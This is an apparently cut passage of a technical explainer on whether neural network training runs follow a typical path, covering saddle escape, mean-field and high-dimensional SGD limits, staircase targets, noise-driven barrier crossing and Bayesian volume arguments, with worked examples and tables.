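Large networks keep runs together only if small differences stay small, and near a saddle they grow. Suppose the limiting dynamics start exactly at a saddle, and small deviations from it grow like e^(γt). The infinitely wide network never leaves the saddle. A network with m neurons starts with a deviation of about 1/√m, which reaches a size of about 1 at this time:

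t = ln(m) / (2γ)

Making the network 100 times as wide delays the escape by only 2.3/γ, and the random deviation still determines the direction of escape. This is consistent with the limit theorems. The deviation at any fixed time shrinks to zero as the width m grows, but the time at which the runs separate also increases with m.

The wide two-weight network avoids this problem. The average of uⱼ² is above zero in every run, so P immediately starts to grow in the same direction each time.

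A problem with one hidden direction, such as phase retrieval, doesn't have this safeguard. Suppose each input x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the target is (v·x)², where v is an unknown unit vector. The model computes (w·x)² and has to learn the unit vector w. Progress depends on the overlap q = w·v, which is 0 if the vectors are perpendicular and 1 or −1 if the model has found the solution.

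The squares of the d components of a random unit vector add up to 1, so each is 1/d on average. The starting overlap is therefore about 1/√d, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The loss is 2(1 − q²), and gradient flow that keeps the length of w at 1 gives:

dq/dt = 4q(1 − q²)

The speed is zero at q = 0, so in the limit of many dimensions every run starts at a point where q does not change. For finite d, the equation has a simple solution in which q² reaches ½ at about t = ln(1/q₀²)/8, where q₀ is the starting overlap.

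| Dimensions | Typical starting overlap | Average time until q² = ½ | Standard deviation of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.31 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1.89 | 0.28 |

More dimensions slow every run but don't reduce the spread between runs. The random sign doesn't affect the predictions, because w = v and w = −v give the same function. Apart from the delays, the runs still follow the same path in prediction space.

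The sign matters in a slightly different problem, where the target is g(v·x) and the model computes g(w·x), with g(z) = z³ + z² − 3z − 1. The overlap now follows:

dq/dt = q(4 + 18q)(1 − q²)

If q starts above zero, it rises to 1 and the model solves the task. If it starts slightly below zero, it falls to −2/9 and stops, where the loss is 7.97, compared with 8 at q = 0. In high dimensions, about half of the runs succeed and half make almost no progress, so no single path is typical, however large d is.

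A wide network of such neurons would have neurons with positive and negative overlaps in every run. The random signs can therefore average out when the network has many neurons, but a large input dimension alone doesn't make the network self-average in this way.

### Noise that survives the limit

This calculation used gradient flow on the exact average loss. In online SGD, each step uses a new random example, which adds noise. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (2022), by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, describes the result for a small set of summary statistics, such as the overlap q. If these statistics behave well enough as the dimension grows, and their future depends only on their current values, they follow this equation in the limit:

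du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dB

Here u stands for the statistics, h for their average drift, and Σ for the strength of the noise. B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. If Σ is zero and every run starts with the same u, the equation gives one path, provided h is smooth enough. If Σ isn't zero, the runs remain random in the limit. The starting values can also stay random. Both kinds of randomness can remain even in infinitely many dimensions.

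Whether the noise survives depends on the size of the steps and on how closely one looks. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, builds on this work. Below a critical step size, the limit is deterministic. At the critical size, an additional term changes the possible outcomes. Near the points where the deterministic dynamics stand still, a rescaled version of the overlap remains random. With a random start, q is about 1/√d, so multiplying it by √d gives a number z of ordinary size, and z follows an equation of this form:

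dz = −kz dt + s dB

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which s sets the noise strength. The process pulls z back towards zero if k is positive and pushes it away from zero if k is negative.

The sign of k depends partly on the information exponent, which is the lowest power of q in the loss. For phase retrieval it is 2, because the loss is 2(1 − q²). Rangriz shows that if the exponent is 3 or more, the process always pulls z back, so the overlap hovers near zero instead of growing quickly from its small starting value. When the exponent is 2, either can happen, and in phase retrieval the step size and noise level determine which.

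Noise can hold a run back because each noisy step also moves w in directions unrelated to v, which lowers the correlation between them. If the push away from zero is stronger, both the starting overlap and the early noise affect the sign of z and the time of escape. Two runs with identical starting weights but different data can then end up with opposite signs of z.

These results come from very simple models. They show that high dimension alone doesn't guarantee a typical path, but they don't show how often this matters in real networks. Real networks may also pass several saddles in a row, each with its own delay.

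### Do networks of realistic width agree?

If the mean-field picture applies to ordinary networks, making them wider should eventually stop changing how they train. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), by Vyas and colleagues, tested this with several architectures and datasets. The networks trained on online data, without repeatedly using the same examples.

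Early in training, wide networks of different widths had the same loss curves and made the same predictions on individual test examples. On CIFAR-5m, a much larger set of images in the style of CIFAR-10, this agreement lasted throughout training at realistic widths. The networks' internal representations and the distributions of their neurons' summed inputs also agreed. These similarities are much stronger evidence of a shared path than matching loss curves alone. The kernel limit can't explain them, because the networks were learning features.

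The differences between widths grew steadily on harder tasks, such as ImageNet and language modelling, and later in training. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. The first is variance between random starts, which was inversely proportional to width, as self-averaging predicts. Quadrupling the width would therefore halve the typical deviation. Averaging the predictions of several networks removes this variance.

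The second cause is a systematic effect of width. Averaging enough narrow networks should remove the variance, but the average still performed worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues call this the bias of narrower width.

Only the variance makes runs of the same width differ, because the bias shifts them all in the same way. Narrow networks could therefore have their own typical path, different from that of very wide networks, so a poor match with the infinite-width limit doesn't show that seeds matter.

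Even very wide networks can still have different weights after their neurons are matched. In 2026, Kiss and colleagues matched classifiers and moved them towards each other. This had an effect, so the matched classifiers can't have been identical.

Mean-field theory doesn't predict that the neurons of two wide networks will match one by one. The networks can have nearly the same density of neurons without such a match, just as two large random samples from one population have nearly the same averages without containing the same individuals. If each neuron has D weights and the neurons spread through all D dimensions, the typical distance from a neuron to its closest counterpart in the other network shrinks only as m^(−1/D), where m is the number of neurons in each network.

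For example, a small colour filter in the first layer of an image classifier has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. Increasing the number of filters from 64 to 64,000 reduces the distance between matching filters in two runs by only about 23%, but makes averages over the filters about 32 times as precise. Matching is easier if training gathers the neurons around a few kinds of features. Otherwise, two runs can make very similar predictions at widths far too small for their neurons to be paired up.

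## Why would networks learn things in a fixed order?

Hacohen and colleagues found that image classifiers with different seeds learn mostly the same images first. Wide networks behave alike because averages over many neurons hardly depend on the seed, but this doesn't explain why a network learns some things before others. The best-understood explanation for a shared order comes from linear networks, where the data can fix the order if the starting weights are small.

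### One component at a time

Consider a network with two layers of weights and no activation function, which turns an input x into W₂W₁x. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. What the network learns then depends only on Σ, a table of the correlations between inputs and target outputs. A singular value decomposition splits this table into components:

Σ = s₁q₁r₁ᵀ + s₂q₂r₂ᵀ + …

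Each component links a pattern of inputs r to a pattern of outputs q, and its strength s measures how closely the two go together. In a table of animals and their properties, for example, one component might link birds to wings and feathers.

The components generally interfere with each other because they share hidden neurons. To avoid this, Saxe and colleagues choose starting weights that give each component its own direction in the hidden layer. Each component's weight into the hidden layer, a, and its weight out of it, b, then follow the equations of the two-weight network, with a target of s instead of 1. If a and b start out equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product m = ab follows:

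dm/dt = (a² + b²)(s − m) = 2m(s − m)

The product grows like e^(2st) while it is small and slows down as it approaches s, so it traces an S-shaped curve. Integrating from the starting size m₀ gives the time it takes to reach m:

t = (1/2s) ln[ m(s − m₀) / (m₀(s − m)) ]

At half strength, m and s − m are equal and cancel:

t = (1/2s) ln((s − m₀)/m₀)

Suppose two components have strengths of 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The stronger one reaches half its strength at time 1.33, when the weaker one is still at 1.4% of its own. The weaker one reaches half its strength at time 3.45.

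The order here depends on the hidden layer. In a network with a single layer of weights, each component would follow dw/dt = s − w. Starting from zero, every component would reach half its final value at the same time, t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The linear model that Mao and colleagues solved also has no hidden layer, but its order comes from inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

### When can the seed change the order?

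If the weaker component starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, it reaches its halfway point at time 1.10, before the stronger one does. The table shows how large a head start it needs to get there first.

| Strengths | Starting size of the stronger component | Head start the weaker one needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.001 | 65 times as large |
| 3 and 1 | 0.000001 | 6,900 times as large |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.001 | 1.7 times as large |
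| 1.1 and 1 | 0.000001 | 3.2 times as large |

The order is therefore most predictable when the strengths are far apart and the starting weights are tiny. Wider networks also make it more predictable, because a component's starting size is a sum over the hidden neurons, and random differences average out as neurons are added. With 100 neurons and random starting weights, the starting size varies by only about 14% between seeds, so a head start of 1.7 times would be rare, though it would be common with only a few neurons.

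If the strengths are equal, the order depends only on the starting sizes. Two components of strength 1 that start at 0.001 and 0.002 reach half their strength at times 3.45 and 3.11. Each takes about 2.2 time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its strength, so the network learns them largely together.

Saxe and colleagues' formula assumes that the components stay separate, which isn't the case with random starting weights, so they compared it with simulations. The training data had 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features, generated from a branching tree so that related patterns had similar features. The formula closely matched the learning curves of linear networks with small random starting weights. It also matched a network with the tanh activation, an S-shaped function that is nearly linear around zero, reasonably well. Across 100 simulations, they measured how much the tanh activation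 and interference between components delayed learning. They warn that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the task.

### From saddle to saddle

For components of strengths 3 and 1, the loss is:

½(3 − m₁)² + ½(1 − m₂)²

The loss starts near 5, drops to 0.5 when the network has learned only the stronger component, and then to 0 when it has also learned the weaker one. If the starting weights are very small, there is a long plateau before each drop. During the first plateau, the network is close to the saddle at the origin, where all the weights are zero. During the second, it is close to another saddle, where it fits the stronger component perfectly and the weights for the weaker one are still almost zero. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

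Near a saddle, a small deviation grows at a different rate in each direction. If the two fastest rates are γ₁ > γ₂, then after time t the deviation along the first direction has grown by a factor of e^((γ₁ − γ₂)t) relative to the second. After a long stay near the saddle, a run therefore leaves almost exactly along the fastest direction, and most of the differences between runs disappear. The starting weights still determine when the run leaves and which way it goes along that direction.

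Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, proved this for the first saddle of a linear network with L layers of weights. As the random starting weights shrink towards zero at fixed width, the run converges to a fixed path, apart from a delay and a rotation of the hidden layers, if the strongest component is unique. A rotation mixes the neurons of a hidden layer, but the function can stay the same because the next layer of a linear network can undo the rotation exactly. Along this path, the network behaves as if each hidden layer had only one neuron.

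The theorem holds with probability 1 for networks with two or three layers of weights. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues prove only that it holds with probability at least ½, because they can't rule out that the run gets stuck at the first saddle or another saddle connected to it. They conjecture that the true probability is 1.

In networks with more than two layers, the result depends on the components being able to mix. Suppose instead that each component had its own separate chain of three equal weights of starting size a₀. It would escape at about time 1/(s·a₀), so a component of strength 1 would overtake one of strength 3 if its weights started more than three times as large, however small both were. In a fully connected network, a run that leans towards the weaker component can speed up by turning towards the stronger one. If its input and output patterns both turn by an angle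 φ, the strength it learns from rises from 1 to:

cos²φ + 3 sin²φ

This is above 1 for any turn, so nothing holds the run at the weaker component.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that after the first saddle the run visits a series of saddles and learns more components along the way. They explain that their proof doesn't carry over because the run might approach the second saddle along an exceptional direction, whereas random starting weights almost never point in one. In deep networks, the landscape also has a different shape around later saddles than around the origin.

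Their experiments fit the conjecture. A network with four layers of weights was trained to complete a 10 × 10 table built from three components, and its loss went through three plateaus. They also trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, using ten seeds each. The loss curves from different seeds became more alike as the networks got wider, whatever the scale of the starting weights.

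The scale of the starting weights did change what the networks learned. In another experiment, networks had to fill in a 30 × 30 table, made up of a single component, from 20% of its entries. With small starting weights, the error on the missing entries approached zero. With large ones, the networks found solutions with almost as many components as possible, which did no better than predicting zero everywhere. Networks with large starting weights begin close to a solution and never pass near a saddle, so the theory of saddle escape doesn't apply to them.

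### Other architectures

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) looked for the same pattern in convolutional networks and in attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. They count a network's units, which are neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads, depending on the architecture.

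Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached its best solution. A network with two neurons can copy this solution by giving both neurons the same input weights and dividing the original output weight between them. It then computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that every point of zero gradient in a narrow network has such copies in wider networks, including deep ones. If the wider network could do better by using its extra neurons, these copies are typically saddles.

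They also prove that units with identical weights stay identical under gradient flow. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time and move from one saddle to the next by adding a single effective unit.

Whether training actually takes this route depends on the architecture. Zhang and colleagues analysed two kinds of two-layer network with small starting weights:

- **Linear in the first-layer weights:** all units turn towards the strongest component in the data, as in the network that Saxe and colleagues solved.
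- **Quadratic in the first-layer weights:** one unit grows much faster than the others. This group includes a simplified form of attention called linear self-attention.

The simplest equation for the quadratic case is dv/dt = v², whose solution is:

v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t)

Suppose two units start at 0.002 and 0.001. The first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second is still at about 0.002. Under ordinary exponential growth, the second would be at 0.5 when the first reached 1. The random seed sets the starting values, so it determines which unit grows first. Which one does so doesn't affect the learned function if the units are interchangeable and the data make one component the fastest to learn.

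The two mechanisms behave differently when components have equal strength. When Zhang and colleagues gave three components the same strength, linear networks learned all three in a single drop in loss after the first plateau, but linear self-attention still learned them in stages. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because the largest starting values lie closer together when there are more heads. Adding neurons to the linear networks had little effect.

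Zhang and colleagues call their account of the later stages heuristic, and they only conjecture which mechanism applies to deep networks. Tanh networks are also an exception to their theory. A tanh network with small weights is almost linear, so its neurons first line up as they would in a linear network. But when the weights grow, neurons with proportional weights no longer act like a single neuron, so the network probably doesn't go from saddle to saddle in general.

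Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long deep networks with smooth activations such as tanh stay near the first saddle. Suppose that the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size. The escape time then scales as follows:

| Layers with small weights | Escape time in proportion to |
|---|---|
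| 1 | 1/Γ |
| 2 | ln(1/ε)/Γ |
| 3 or more | 1/(Γε^(r−2)) |

Γ is the length of E[yx], the vector of average products between the target y and each input. With four small layers, halving the starting weights makes the plateau four times as long. The total number of layers changes only the constant.

The analysis also shows that a network need not learn one feature per stage. When a target has a single output that combines several nonlinear features, all the features begin to emerge together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. This happens because the network is almost linear near the origin, and a linear function with one output has only one direction to learn, E[yx]. The result supports a typical path out of the first saddle but not a sequence of separate features. The theory requires Γ > 0 and covers only the escape from that saddle.

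Smooth activations are close to linear near zero, but ReLU is not. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore studied the fastest way out of the first saddle in a deep ReLU network. They prove that the later layers pass on approximately one pattern along this route. In layer ℓ, the strongest pattern exceeds every other by a factor whose lower bound grows like ℓ^(1/4), so a layer must be 16 times as deep for the bound to double. The first layers can carry more patterns, and they give an example in which the first layer needs two.

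Training from a random start may not leave the first saddle along the fastest escape direction, and this is the main gap in the case for typicality. Bantzis and colleagues show how the direction of the weights settles on some escape direction, but their theorem describes only the fastest one. They conjecture that training then passes by more saddles, and that the number of patterns in the narrowest part of the network gradually increases.

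Proofs that cover the whole course of training exist only for special cases. One case Zhang and colleagues name is the limit of small starting weights in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also lists results for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data, but calls the full course of training an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

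### Staircases

In the linear network, the components are independent, so the network could in principle learn them in any order. In other tasks, learning one part makes another part learnable.

Suppose the input consists of d independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is x₁ + x₁x₂. Take a neuron with small input weights w, activation h and an output weight of 1. At first the network's output is near zero, so the error is roughly the target itself. Gradient flow then changes the weights at these rates:

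dw₁/dt = E[(x₁ + x₁x₂) x₁ h′(w·x)] ≈ h′(0)
dw₂/dt = E[(x₁ + x₁x₂) x₂ h′(w·x)] ≈ h″(0) w₁

The weight w₁ starts growing immediately because x₁ is correlated with the target. The gradient for w₂ is almost zero at first, because x₂ alone doesn't predict the target, but it grows with w₁. Once the neuron responds to x₁, the gradient for w₂ reflects how the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

Without the term x₁, the rate for w₁ would be about h″(0)w₂, so each weight would grow only in proportion to the other. The two-weight network follows the same equations near its saddle. If the target were x₁x₂x₃ alone, each weight's rate would be proportional to the product of the other two. Random starting weights are typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. The starting rate would therefore be of order 0.01 for a product of two inputs and 0.0001 for a product of three.

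*The merged-staircase property* (2022) turns this into a condition on the target. A target is a merged staircase if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a merged staircase, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ isn't. The paper proves that a two-layer network can learn a target of a few variables from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has this property. The condition is also nearly sufficient.

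Missing steps cause delays but don't make learning impossible. The paper trained networks on two targets with gaps:

| Target | Missing steps | Examples needed to escape the saddle |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | about d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | about d^2.7 |

Taken literally, these formulas give 10,000 and 250,000 examples for 100 inputs. In both cases, the solution to an equation for the limit of infinitely many inputs stayed at the saddle, because the starting weights shrink to zero in that limit.

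Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure such gaps by the leap, the largest number of new variables that a single term adds when the terms are in the best order. The two targets in the table have leaps of 2 and 3. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors, the running time of SGD grows as:

d^max(leap, 2)

With 100 inputs, raising the leap from 2 to 3 would make learning take about 100 times as long. The paper proves a version of the conjecture for a class of functions with normally distributed inputs, using two-layer networks and a modified SGD. In this setting, the network learns the relevant variables one after another as training moves from saddle to saddle.

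The staircase gives a stronger reason for a shared order than differences in strength do. In high dimensions, a network is unlikely to learn x₁x₂x₃x₄ before the simpler terms that lead up to it, whatever the seed, because the gradient towards x₁x₂x₃x₄ is tiny until the network has learned those terms. But the staircase doesn't fix the order in which a network learns variables with equivalent roles, such as x₁ and x₂ in the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

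### Do nonlinear networks learn simple things first?

A loss curve with steps is the most visible sign of learning in stages. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of six architectures, including ReLU networks, convolutional networks and linear self-attention, on tasks that needed two units. All six paused at a solution that one unit could express, then moved to one that used two. Because the tasks were built to have two stages, the results show that the mechanism can operate, but not how common it is. Rawal and DeWeese cite earlier work that found stepwise loss curves in larger image networks, including residual networks and vision transformers, when researchers varied the starting weights or how strongly the features change.

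Networks can also learn simple functions first without visible steps. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues in which a linear classifier could account for the early improvement of a network trained by SGD, and the network learned more complex functions later. One would expect this order from a network with smooth activations and small weights, but Mao and colleagues' analysis suggests it could also arise near the kernel limit, where networks also learn some directions much faster than others.

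A related idea is that a network might first use simple statistics of the data, such as the average brightness of each pixel in a class of images, and only later use relationships among many pixels. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) argues for this order, and *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) makes a similar case for transformers.

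Learning from simple to complex is a looser pattern than the order Hacohen and colleagues measured. Two runs could both learn a linear classifier first but rely on different inputs, or they could learn the same complex features in different orders. The linear theory is more specific because it predicts when the network learns each component, but it has to assume a much simpler network.

### When does a saddle have several equally fast exits?

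We can predict how a run will leave a saddle only if one direction grows faster than all the others. When several directions tie, the random seed determines which one the run follows. How this affects the path depends on why they tie.

Many ties come from symmetries of the network. The two-weight network can leave the origin with both weights positive or both negative, the hidden layers of a linear network can be rotated, and any head in linear self-attention can grow first. Switching between these options doesn't change the function the network computes, and gradient descent preserves the symmetry, so the predictions follow the same path even when the weights leave in different directions.

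Other ties come from the data. If two components are equally strong, a network that has learned only the first computes a different function from one that has learned only the second. A linear network mostly learns both at once, so neither comes first. Linear self-attention still learns in stages, so the random seed would have to determine which component comes first. Three equal components could be learned in six different orders, all ending at the same function.

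Exact ties are unlikely in real data, but near ties can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues calculate how far a linear network separates its directions before it leaves the first saddle. If the starting weights have size ε and the two largest strengths are s₁ and s₂, then by the time the weights in the first direction reach a size of about 1, those in the second have reached about:

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

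When the two directions have strengths of 3 and 1, starting weights of 0.001 keep the second direction down to 0.01. For strengths of 1.1 and 1, the same separation would require starting weights of 10⁻²², so with starting weights of any realistic size the network leaves the saddle along a mixture of both directions.

Equally fast exits can also lead to different final solutions. Suppose that two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are identical in every training example, and that the target equals both. The network gives each input its own chain of three equal weights, so its output is a₁³x₁ + a₂³x₂. If the inputs have a variance of 1, gradient flow gives:

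da₁/dt = a₁²(1 − a₁³ − a₂³)
da₂/dt = a₂²(1 − a₁³ − a₂³)

Dividing each equation by the square of its weight shows that 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ fall at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. If a₁ starts at 0.02 and a₂ at 0.01, this difference is 50. Training ends with a₁ near 1 and a₂ near 0.02, so the network relies almost entirely on x₁. With the starting weights swapped, it relies on x₂. With chains of two weights, the ratio a₁/a₂ would stay constant, and the trained network would give x₁ 80% of the total weight and x₂ 20%.

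Swapping the two inputs leaves the training loss unchanged but changes the network's output when the inputs differ. The two runs have identical loss curves and the same predictions on every training example, but on a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, one outputs a value near 1 and the other a value near −1.

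## Do noise and volume favour one path over the others?

When several routes lead to low loss, the random seed determines which one a network follows, but some routes may be more likely than others. Noise during training should carry a network over a low barrier more often than over a high one. Some solutions also fill a much larger volume of weight space than others, so random starts may reach them more often. Either effect could make one outcome typical even though others exist.

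### The cheapest way over a barrier

Suppose a network sits at a minimum of the loss, and small, uniform random errors disturb the gradient. Its weights then follow:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2ε) dB

B is Brownian motion, and ε is the noise level. Without noise, the network would never leave, but random pushes can carry it out if they happen to work against the gradient for long enough. Freidlin–Wentzell theory, developed from 1969 onwards, gives the probability of such rare events.

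Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, derives the main formula in a few lines. If the weights move at a velocity v instead of −∇L, the noise must supply the difference, v + ∇L. Over a short time Δt, the probability of a push of this size is proportional to:

exp( −|v + ∇L|² Δt / (4ε) )

Pushes at different times are independent, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add up. The probability of a whole path is therefore roughly e^(−S/ε), where S is the action of the path:

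S = ¼ ∫ |dθ/dt + ∇L|² dt

Moving downhill along the gradient has an action of zero, because dθ/dt and ∇L cancel. To find the cost of a climb, we can rewrite the square:

S = ¼ ∫ |dθ/dt − ∇L|² dt + L(end) − L(start)

The integral can't be negative, and it is zero when the network follows a downhill path in reverse. The lowest action for reaching a mountain pass in the landscape is therefore the height of the pass above the minimum. Moving downhill from the pass adds no action.

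Suppose two passes lead out of the minimum, one 0.10 above it and the other 0.12. The lower pass is favoured by a factor of about e^(0.02/ε), and the average wait for a crossing grows like e^(0.10/ε):

| Noise level ε | Odds in favour of the lower pass | e^(0.10/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 to 1 | 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

As the noise gets weaker, almost all crossings follow the path of least action closely. This is a form of path typicality, but it applies only to runs that leave the same minimum. The last column shows that noise weak enough to make the route almost certain also makes crossings too rare to occur in any training run.

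These estimates omit factors outside the exponential, such as the width of each pass. If such factors made the higher pass ten times as easy to get through, training would cross it more often than the lower pass at a noise level of 0.01, but not at 0.001.

### The noise of SGD

*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to the discrete steps of SGD. If the gradient errors have variance σ² in every direction and the learning rate is η, the result corresponds to a noise level of ε = ησ²/2. Halving the learning rate halves ε, which squares the odds, from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1.

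A test of the theory used a function of two variables with three minima, with 500 runs started in the middle one for each learning rate η. The average time to reach the lowest minimum grew exponentially with 1/η, as predicted. Some runs went there directly, while others first fell into the minimum on the opposite side and had to climb back out. According to the function's formula, the pass on that side is only about half as high as the one towards the lowest minimum, so the easiest way out of the middle led away from the lowest minimum.

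In a neural network, the noise comes from differences between training examples, so it varies with place and direction. *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor* (2015) gives the action for this case, which measures each push relative to the local noise. If D is the table of noise strengths in different directions, the action becomes:

S = ¼ ∫ (dθ/dt + ∇L)ᵀ D⁻¹ (dθ/dt + ∇L) dt

Suppose the noise has twice the variance all the way up to the higher pass. This halves the effective climb from 0.12 to 0.06, and at ε = 0.01 the network would take the higher pass about 55 times as often as the lower one. The direction of the noise also matters, because noise can't push a network in a direction where its variance is zero. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019) shows that the pattern of the noise can affect both how soon SGD leaves a minimum and where it exits.

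Noise also affects where SGD spends its time in the long run. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) proved that SGD with a constant learning rate eventually concentrates around the region with the lowest "energy". This quantity depends on both the loss and the noise, so the region need not have the lowest loss.

Both of these papers assume some noise in every direction, which is a strong assumption for large networks. The gradient of a batch is an average of the gradients of single examples, so if a network has more weights than training examples, the noise covers only some directions. With a squared-error loss, each example's gradient is zero when the network fits every example exactly, so the noise disappears and the network stays at that point.

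### Does training need to cross barriers?

The theory describes escapes from a minimum, but a run that starts from random weights may go downhill all the way. In the two-weight network, runs A and B both have an action of zero, as does gradient flow from any other start. Which of these paths is more common therefore depends on how often random starting weights fall in each region, not on the action. The same is true at a saddle, where every downhill exit has an action of zero.

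In the experiments with copied networks, the separation between copies also doesn't look like a rare escape. The copies separate most easily at the start of training, long before they settle into a minimum, and Kwok and colleagues saw this even when both copies received identical noise. Least-action paths are more relevant when a network stays in one place for a long time and then suddenly moves.

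### Training as sampling

The argument from volume is easiest to state in Bayesian terms. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and increases the probability of weights that fit the data well to give a new distribution, called the posterior. A region of weight space can have high posterior probability because its weights fit the data very well or because it contains a great many weights that fit fairly well.

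SGD with a constant learning rate settles into a distribution over weights. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) proposes choosing the settings so that this distribution approximates the posterior. A single run could then approximately sample from the posterior. But *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would match the standard sampling equation only if its noise were the same everywhere and in every direction.

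Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the endpoints of many runs instead. They trained a network a million times, each time from random weights, to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They stopped each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 test images. They counted each pattern of 100 answers as one function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible functions.

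The Bayesian alternative to gradient descent is to draw random weights many times, keep only the networks that classify every training image correctly, and count how often each function occurs. This would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the result with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that corresponds to an infinitely wide network with random weights.

The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. Functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Bayesian ones. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimizers, architectures and datasets. They concluded that networks generalise well mainly because random weights favour simple functions, not because of a special property of SGD.

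The agreement is less surprising than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Both methods misclassified fewer than two of the 100 test images on average, so the common functions differed on only a few images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. Much of the agreement may arise simply because the same images are hard for both methods.

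Even if the SGD and Bayesian probabilities agreed perfectly, we could not infer the path from them. SGD's probability for a function is the chance of reaching it from a random start by any path, and the Bayesian procedure has no path. Two runs could reach the same function after learning the images in opposite orders. The test also doesn't show that one endpoint is typical, since 90% of the runs were spread over tens of functions.

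### Weighing loss against volume

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, calculates how the posterior divides its probability between regions of weight space. It measures how quickly the volume of good weights shrinks as we become stricter about the loss. If V(t) is the volume of weights whose loss is within t of the minimum, then for small t, apart from logarithmic factors:

V(t) ∝ t^λ

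The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In the two-weight network, the solutions form the curve ab = 1, and the weights with a loss below t fill a band around it whose width is proportional to √t, so λ is ½. If the loss were (a² + b²)/2 instead, with a single lowest point, the weights would fill a disc of area 2πt, and λ would be 1. Lowering t from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area, but the band only to a tenth. When λ is small, the solution is highly degenerate, meaning that the weights can change in many ways with little or no effect on the loss.

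With n training examples, the posterior mostly covers weights whose average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and taking the negative logarithm gives λ ln n. Together with the loss L at the best point in the region and a roughly constant term c, this gives the region's free energy:

F = nL + λ ln n + c

The posterior probability of the region is proportional to e^(−F). The loss term grows faster with the number of examples, n, than the λ term does, so degenerate solutions with a higher loss can be more probable when there are few examples, but solutions with a lower loss are more probable when there are many.

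Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated this trade-off exactly for a small network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Each input has two weights, which we can draw as an arrow in a plane. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

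| Solution | Loss L | Coefficient λ | Constant c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.62 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's coefficient is higher by 1.5 because it fixes three more numbers, two weights and a bias (a constant added to a neuron's input), and each adds ½. Subtracting the pentagon's free energy from the hexagon's gives:

−0.02055n + 1.5 ln n + 2.75

With 400 examples, the difference is 3.5, so the pentagon is about 34 times as probable as the hexagon. With 601, the two are equally probable, and with 1,000, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

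### Do SGD runs make the same transitions?

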